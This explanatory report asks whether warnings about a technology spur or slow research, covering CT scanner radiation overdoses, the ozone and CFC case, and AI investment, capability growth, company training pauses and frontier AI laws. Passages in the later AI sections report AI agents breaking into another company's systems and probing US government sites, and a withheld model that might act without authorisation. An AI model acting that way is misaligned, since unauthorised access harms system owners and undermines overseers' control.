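A CT scanner combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told hospitals about overdoses at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The hospital had set up a scanner wrongly and given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation in two years. The share of patients who believed that a CT scan could raise their risk of cancer was 3% in a 2002 survey and 25% in a 2010 survey.

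Galasso and Luo sorted US patents on radiation diagnostic devices from 2005 to 2015 into 140 categories. Eight covered safety, such as shielding patients or controlling their exposure. The other 132 were the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. From 2010 onwards, there were about 110% more safety patents than expected from the trend in the other categories.

The published figures imply these yearly averages:

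| Patents per year | 2005–09 | 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety categories | 14 | 27 |
| All other categories | 403 | 386 |
| Total | 417 | 413 |

Safety patents nearly doubled, but the total number of patents hardly changed. Safety was a small part of the field, so the increase came to only about 13 more patents a year. The table somewhat understates the shift toward safety, because the share of other patents that listed a safety feature as a secondary classification rose from 9% to 19%.

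This comparison may overstate the increase, because the same 37 organisations held 87% of the safety patents and 68% of the others, and they may have moved engineers from image quality to safety. Galasso and Luo therefore tried comparing safety patents with patents for medical implants or for scanners that work without radiation, and found increases of 56 to 87%. The increase fell to 36% when they used implant patents and left out every organisation that had both kinds. But that excluded more than half of the safety patents, and large manufacturers had responded the most, so 36% is probably too low.

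#### Old ideas that became worth selling

New products appeared faster than the patents did. Applications to sell radiation diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to those for other medical devices, and nearly all of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose. Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the dose or an alarm when it was too high.

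Manufacturers also revived a more ambitious method called iterative reconstruction, in which a computer starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. It can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower, and its images looked artificial until radiologists got used to them. Before the overdoses, doctors had mainly asked for sharper images, so manufacturers had little reason to accept these drawbacks.

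Doctors also ordered fewer scans. Among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to procedures with little or no radiation. But hospitals replaced or upgraded CT scanners about 25% more often relative to chest X-ray machines. Fear thus reduced the use of CT while increasing demand for newer scanners. The fall in use did not last. *Dose Exposure vs. Diagnostic Accuracy*, from the radiologists' society RSNA, puts the number of US CT procedures at about 74 million a year, compared with 62 million in 2006.

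#### Other possible causes

Regulators may have caused some of the change. The FDA's *Initiative to Reduce Unnecessary Radiation Exposure from Medical Imaging* began in 2010, and the manufacturers' association wrote new standards for dose alarms. But neither the agency's recommendations nor the standards called for iterative reconstruction, the more expensive work. Demand from hospitals better explains that work, although manufacturers may also have expected stricter rules later.

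Because the overdoses were accidents, they are an imperfect guide to the effect of a warning. Fischer (2019), writing in a trade magazine, instead credits a 2009 report by an expert council, which is closer to a warning. It said that Americans' exposure to medical radiation had risen dramatically. The report and the overdoses came in the same year, so the patent figures cannot separate their effects. However, scans fell most in California and Alabama, where the overdoses happened, and a national report does not explain that pattern. Scans fell in other states too, so the report may have contributed.

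### The ozone warning of 1974

The search for chemicals that would not damage the ozone layer began with a 1974 warning by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, the two chemists predicted a loss of 7 to 13% of the ozone layer in 15 years, based almost entirely on laboratory experiments and computer projections.

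The warning soon affected sales. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Other companies followed before the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The switch took very little research, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed.

Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators was much harder. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s and found several candidates. But manufacturers expected these to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and ended their research programmes around 1981. In September 1986, DuPont blamed the lack of incentives from the market or regulators. It estimated that with such incentives, companies could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years.

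The warning had also weakened by then. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% a few years earlier to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration opposed new environmental rules. These years are therefore weak evidence about what a warning can do while scientists still firmly support it.

### After the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which covered research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. That May, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their production and use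 of CFCs over roughly a decade and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents and scientific papers that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes for CFCs. Dugoua drew the comparison group from a list of hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. From that list, Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or paper counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the CFC substitutes before 1987.

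Work on the substitutes was rare and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply:

| | Patents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Extra per substitute per year afterwards | 21 | 13 |
| Increase, counting each substitute separately | Almost 400% | 576% |
| Increase, counting each document once | 135% | 177% |
| First year with a statistically clear increase | 1989 | 1990 |

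The lower percentages are safer to cite because many patents mention several substitutes, and the higher estimate counts each of those patents several times. For the lower estimate, Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as a single subject and compared it with a weighted mix of pollutants that had matched it before the treaty. Even by this estimate, patents more than doubled.

Dugoua found that research on safer chemicals grew, but did not measure whether chemical companies cut other research to pay for it. The study therefore does not show whether total research stayed the same.

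#### Whether the substitutes were ready already

Dugoua found that patenting of substitutes increased gradually over several years after the treaty, with no early spike. This is evidence against accounts that the treaty succeeded because companies already had substitutes. If companies had been keeping finished inventions secret, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market. In addition, 87% of the companies that patented work on the substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. DuPont and its competitor Allied probably had a head start, since they applied for some important patents within weeks of the signing.

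In March 1988, DuPont said that substitutes for CFCs in key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company had recently tested a promising replacement for a CFC-based solvent and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. Chemists had known many of the candidate molecules for decades, but nobody had shown that they were safe, worked in real equipment and could be made cheaply in bulk.

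The treaty may have helped pay for this work. Limits on CFCs would make them scarcer and more expensive, and the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits. DuPont said it would spend most of its increased CFC profits on research into alternatives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

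### The warning's part in the treaty

There was little research on the substitutes for thirteen years after the 1974 warning, but a great deal within two years of a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol. This suggests that the warning alone persuaded people to make cheap changes, but that they did little expensive research until there was a binding rule. Research also did not increase in the two years after the Vienna Convention. This is only weak support, because patenting took about two years to increase after the Montreal Protocol as well.

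The research boom followed a much stronger warning as well as a treaty. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Dugoua tested whether public pressure could explain the boom by looking at six substitutes with only industrial uses, which consumers would never see. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, so public pressure was probably not the main cause. But the new evidence also led companies to expect stricter rules. The increase is best understood as the effect of all the rules from 1987 to 1992, including those that companies expected.

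In defense of warnings, there would very likely have been no treaty without the 1974 warning. When British scientists found the ozone hole, the 1974 theory already offered an explanation, and governments signed before anyone had confirmed it. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative.

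The warning also helped change DuPont's interests. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the loss of the spray can market left American producers with too many factories, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price, and few competitors could make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available. DuPont therefore stood to gain from an international limit, and its support made the treaty much easier to reach.

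Even so, the treaty depended on events the warning did not cause. Benedick recalled that few observers in 1986 and 1987 expected governments to agree on strong controls. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration to approve the treaty. The warning was probably necessary for the later research but far from sufficient. In 1980, the EPA proposed limiting CFCs in products other than sprays. If it had succeeded, the research might have taken off several years earlier.

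### Conditions for a turn toward safer research

In both cases people could measure the harm. Hospitals could compare the radiation doses of two scanners, and regulators could rank chemicals by how much ozone they destroyed. But inventors may neglect harms that nobody is measuring. HFC-134a, which became the main replacement in car air conditioners, does not damage the ozone layer, but it is a more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

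Engineers also knew where to start on a safer version. Iterative reconstruction dated from the 1970s, and the first patents on the families of chemicals that replaced CFCs dated from the 1930s. Both took years of further work. Where nobody has a promising idea for a safer version, Galasso and Luo's model suggests that fear will mainly reduce research.

Finally, buyers or the law had to reward the safer version. Hospitals would pay for lower-dose scanners without a law requiring it because their own patients benefited, and some advertised the new technology to those patients. But the ozone layer protects everyone, so a family that paid more for a refrigerator without CFCs would get no more protection from the sun than neighbours who bought a cheaper one with them. Companies therefore had little reason to develop CFC substitutes until a treaty took the cheaper refrigerators off the market.

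## AI investment and progress after the warnings

In January 2015, the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, signed a public letter about the risks of AI. Other signers included Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI that December, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who now criticizes the "doomer narrative". Since then, the warnings have become much stronger and the industry has grown enormously.

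### What the warnings asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems do what people want, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They also observed that even small improvements in AI had become worth large sums, which was attracting more investment. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000.

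Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more. It published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include every major developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules during the pause. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

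For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing "with almost every line". The sample is small and may not be typical, but it suggests that the lack of a pause is a poor measure of whether the letter achieved what its signatories wanted.

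In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no specific action, so a company could sign it without changing what it did.

The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg, 22 October 2025). More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive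 tasks. Under that definition, companies could keep improving their existing models for some time without breaking the ban.

In July 2026, AI company employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, the petition had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by 4 August.

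Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Only the March 2023 letter and the 2025 statement called for a halt to building something, and the 2025 statement concerned systems that did not exist. There is no reason to expect that the other warnings directly reduced investment.

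### Investment and computing power

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, put worldwide private investment in AI at $91.9 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 level but 27% below 2021. Investment dipped again in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The next edition put the 2023 total at about $96 billion, which is higher than the earlier figure for 2022 only because that edition counted investment slightly differently. Investment then rose 44.5% in 2024, when the United States alone accounted for $109 billion.

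The dip in 2023 is not good evidence that the warnings scared investors. The fall had begun a year before the pause letter, as rising interest rates hurt technology companies. The letter was about large generative models, which produce text, images or code, yet private investment in generative AI grew almost ninefold that year, to $25.2 billion. If investors had been reacting to the letter, that investment should have fallen first.

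Spending on data centres followed a similar path. The annual reports of three of the biggest builders give these figures for capital spending, much of it on data centres and the computers inside them:

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
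| Total | 87.4 | 88.5 | 136.2 | 228.2 |

Total spending barely grew in 2023 because Meta was cutting costs of all kinds after its share price collapsed in 2022. Spending then rose more than two and a half times over the next two years.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 in 2020, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. These estimates imply growth of about 4.5-fold a year before the pause letter and 3.9-fold a year after it. If the earlier rate had continued, the largest model of July 2025 would have used about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate for Grok 4 is roughly 27% lower, which corresponds to a delay of two and a half months.

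Crediting the letter with that delay would be a mistake, because companies do not usually publish their compute figures, and an estimate for one model could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than enough to erase the gap. Companies also started to use more of their computing power for running models and for kinds of training that the older estimates hardly covered. But given the same uncertainty, a delay of a few months is still possible.

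By 2026 AI companies also had large revenues. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai about OpenAI's two-week training pause, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, up 18% from the first, and an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was over $11.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed because it was growing more slowly than Anthropic, not because they feared its technology. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion the next quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier.

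### Capability

METR, an independent organisation, tests AI models on tasks, usually in software, and estimates the length of task each model completes half the time. It measures length by the hours a skilled person would need. The first three columns below come from METR's results as reported in *AI Safety Briefing*, and the last follows from the models' release dates.

| Model | Release | Task length | Doubling time since previous row |
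|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 3 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4 months |

In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

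GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in the same month, so the table shows progress before and after both. Progress sped up after the letter and later sped up again. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about a tenfold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold at the pace before GPT-4.

These figures rule out a large, lasting slowdown in the improvement of the best public models, at least on this kind of task. If the doubling time had stayed at eight months after March 2023, models would have been managing tasks of about 35 minutes in April 2025, but they were managing tasks of two hours. Warnings could have seriously held AI back only if progress would otherwise have been several times faster than it was.

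### A small slowdown could still have happened

Suppose that without the letter, the length of tasks models could complete would have doubled every four and a half months after GPT-4 instead of every five. Models would then have managed tasks of about three hours in April 2025. The letter would have delayed the field by three months, and nobody could have detected the delay from METR's results.

Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia who signed the letter, thought it had slowed companies down by giving them "some cover" for caution. He also told Struckman and Kupiec that it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even more. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This may not have been a concession to the letter, which he also criticised. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month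 earlier and may not have been ready to start training GPT-5.

AI companies' own delays in 2026 are easier to date. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. According to Liu, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Some of that work had resumed, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Altman expected the slowdown to affect later models, and OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement.

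OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September and said it would resume only once it had more safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but might act without authorisation. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By the end of November, OpenAI had released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

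OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models, so public warnings probably weren't the main cause. Anthropic's pause is a better example of restraint without an accident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to at least January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend).

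Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula for a lasting delay, six weeks at METR's doubling time would shorten the tasks a company's models can handle by 23%. That is an upper estimate for Anthropic, because its researchers could keep improving models it had already pretrained. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This should delay progress by less than two weeks, since researchers can still use the older models.

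Even a real delay of that size would be hard to see from outside. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that METR estimated Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If a company working at double speed did nothing for six weeks of a 13-week quarter, it would still make 14 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed, so a comparison with the previous year would not reveal the delay.

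The delays also fall far short of what some critics want. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a slowdown would also require an international agreement.

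### The fear that warnings would cut research

Robert Atkinson, then president of ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, argued in 2016 that alarm about AI could lead to cuts in AI research. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that if the public came to see AI as a threat to humanity, politicians would be less willing to fund it, and society would lose the economic growth it could bring. In January of that year, ITIF had given its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of innovation, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and had singled out Musk and Stephen Hawking.

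Public research budgets are the fairest test of this argument. According to the AI Index, US federal spending on AI research outside defence rose from about $560 million in fiscal 2018 to $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022. Some of this increase may come from agencies relabelling older projects as AI, but there is no sign of the cuts Atkinson feared, and private investment grew far more.

Atkinson's mechanism was reasonable, since European governments gave up on GM crops after public opinion turned. But it depends on politicians being alarmed enough to act, and in 2016 hardly any were. The warnings he objected to had also mostly asked for safety research. The 2023 letter did more to change public opinion. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported six months later that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", but that voters had begun telling pollsters about their fears and governments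 were hurrying to regulate. A cut could therefore still come through new laws or local opposition to data centres, years after the first warnings.

It is also hard to find an example of doom talk deterring investment in safety, as Huang says it does. The nearest is OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The decision may have delayed some new investment, but management made it, and investors had not refused to invest. Anthropic, whose leaders warn about AI at least as often, filed to go public that autumn.

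### How fear helped to found AI companies

The best evidence that warnings sped up AI comes from the founding of the companies that now lead it. Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI, saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

DeepMind's early history supports part of this. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he co-founded the company. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and used it to meet the investor Peter Thiel, as Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021). Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first big backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about AI, also invested, as did Musk, who later said he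 had wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

Fear of AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. That May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to emails released in the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI. If someone was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

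In the emails, Altman followed the same reasoning that led the United States to build the atomic bomb. He accepted the warning, concluded that restraint would not stop a rival, and decided to compete. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, emailed Musk to remind him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he had feared Hassabis might create one.

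Fear of AI also motivated much of OpenAI's early funding. Musk proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion, although OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain a say in how it handled safety.

Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was also funding work on AI risk, led the second, of $580 million. If people worried about AI had not invested first, ordinary investors might still have funded a new laboratory run by well-known researchers.

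Anthropic's reputation for caution still helps it hire. Amodei says that many of its recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He calls the wider strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set this example, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. The recruits presumably work on more than safety, so the warnings add to capabilities work when they attract engineers who would otherwise have worked outside AI.

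### Talk of danger as advertising

Some critics think that warnings attract money more directly, by advertising how powerful the product is. When the pause letter came out, one group of AI critics accused its signatories of hype for making existing language models sound more capable than they were. OpenAI had drawn similar complaints in February 2019, when it said that GPT-2 might be too easy to misuse and held back the full model. Newspapers around the world covered GPT-2, although by METR's measure it could only do tasks that take a person less than four seconds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July.

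The timing fits the advertising theory, but Microsoft's correspondence points to a different motive. In a June 2019 email, made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told its chief executive that he was "very, very worried" about how far the company had fallen behind Google in training large models. He was reacting to what Google's models could do and how much computing equipment it had built, so he already knew that language models were powerful without OpenAI telling him.

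The companies' behaviour in 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. After the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were only a bid for favourable regulation or an election trick. Both companies had delayed training by the end of November. Holding back a model is expensive, particularly for a company whose investors are already impatient, so it would be a poor way to advertise it.

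But outsiders cannot fully check such delays. Some readers quoted by Liu suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or that laboratories would start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly. A company could also gain from a warning even if its leaders sincerely believed it.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was attracting money before most of the warnings. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image recognition contest. The network got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Google bought their small company in March 2013 after an auction that also included Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Facebook opened an AI laboratory that December, before Bostrom's book came out in July 2014.

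Amodei's career is a small piece of evidence for this view. He is one of the people most associated with warnings about AI, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. He was working on its risks by 2016.

The largest investments came after AI products had succeeded. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The ninefold rise in generative AI investment that year followed both ChatGPT and the warnings, so the annual figures cannot separate their effects. But ChatGPT's popularity is a far better explanation for the rise than the pause letter.

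It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Google also had capable chatbots before ChatGPT, but it was more cautious than OpenAI about releasing them. After ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red" and set up a faster review process for launches, while Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today".

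If fear of AI was necessary for OpenAI's founding, as Altman's emails suggest, it probably made that race start earlier. Somebody would most likely have released a popular chatbot eventually, because several companies had the method, the data and the chips. It seems plausible that the fear sped this up by several months to two years, although nobody has measured the effect. On this evidence, the early writings about superintelligence sped AI up by persuading a few dozen founders and donors when a few million dollars could make a difference. The petitions of the 2020s reached far more people, but by then the industry no longer needed such warnings to attract founders and money.

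### Money and staff for AI safety

The 2015 letter did bring in money for the research its signatories had asked for. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, which was a lot for the field at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists only a few small organisations working on such risks, and the two best known had budgets of about $1 million a year each. Even if researchers had spent all of Musk's gift in one year, the gift and those two budgets together would have come to about a quarter of 1% of private investment in AI at its 2013 level.

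Safety funding has grown since then, but AI investment has grown at least as fast. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, by then the largest donor in the field, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. A full year at that rate would be $96 million, less than 0.1% of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2024. That figure excludes spending by other donors, government institutes and the companies' own safety teams. The British government, for instance, announced £100 million for an AI safety taskforce a month after the pause letter.

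The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but they still made up only about 2% of all AI papers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Capital spending by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 came to about $200 million for each of those 1,100 people.

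Companies' promises about safety have not always lasted. In July 2023, weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

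Some companies devoted a larger share of their resources to safety in 2026. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system, which is designed to flag suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post about Amodei's essay. These changes could easily be worth more than all the philanthropic money. But neither company publishes regular figures on how much of its staff, budget or computing power goes to safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overall share has risen.

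## AI rules, data centres and official requests to stop

Although warnings about AI did not scare off investors, they could still slow the technology by leading to binding limits. By December 2026, the European Union and two American states had passed laws on the most capable models, and hundreds of American communities had banned or paused data centres. AI companies had also stopped some of their own research, in one case because the US government asked them to. Only these research stoppages clearly held back frontier work, and public warnings had little to do with them.

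### What the frontier AI laws require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document how it built the model. Companies with the largest models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

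| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training, above which the strictest duties apply | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
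| Limit on training | None | None | None |

A company can obey all three laws and still train a model of any size at any speed. The closest thing to a limit is in a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

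The American fines are also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's fines could hurt them, but the European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

There is no sign that these laws slowed progress in AI capabilities. METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell to 3.6 months in 2026, when the European and Californian rules were both in force. Testing and paperwork may take a company days or weeks for each model, but the leading developers did much of this before any law required it.

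Regulators have sometimes stopped people from using a product. On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The regulator's complaint was about personal data and the lack of age checks, though the order can look like a response to the pause letter because it came nine days later. The order probably had no effect on OpenAI's research.

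### How far warnings shaped the laws

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments began drafting some in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied to the pause letter with their own letter, sharing some of its concerns and promising rules for powerful models. The pause letter probably strengthened their negotiating position, but governments were already drafting rules, and ChatGPT's popularity would have made them hard to leave out.

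The link is much clearer in California. The Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction, and in 2024 an advocacy group tied to it co-sponsored a bill, SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning, supported it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later kept the bill's reporting requirements but dropped the ban on release.

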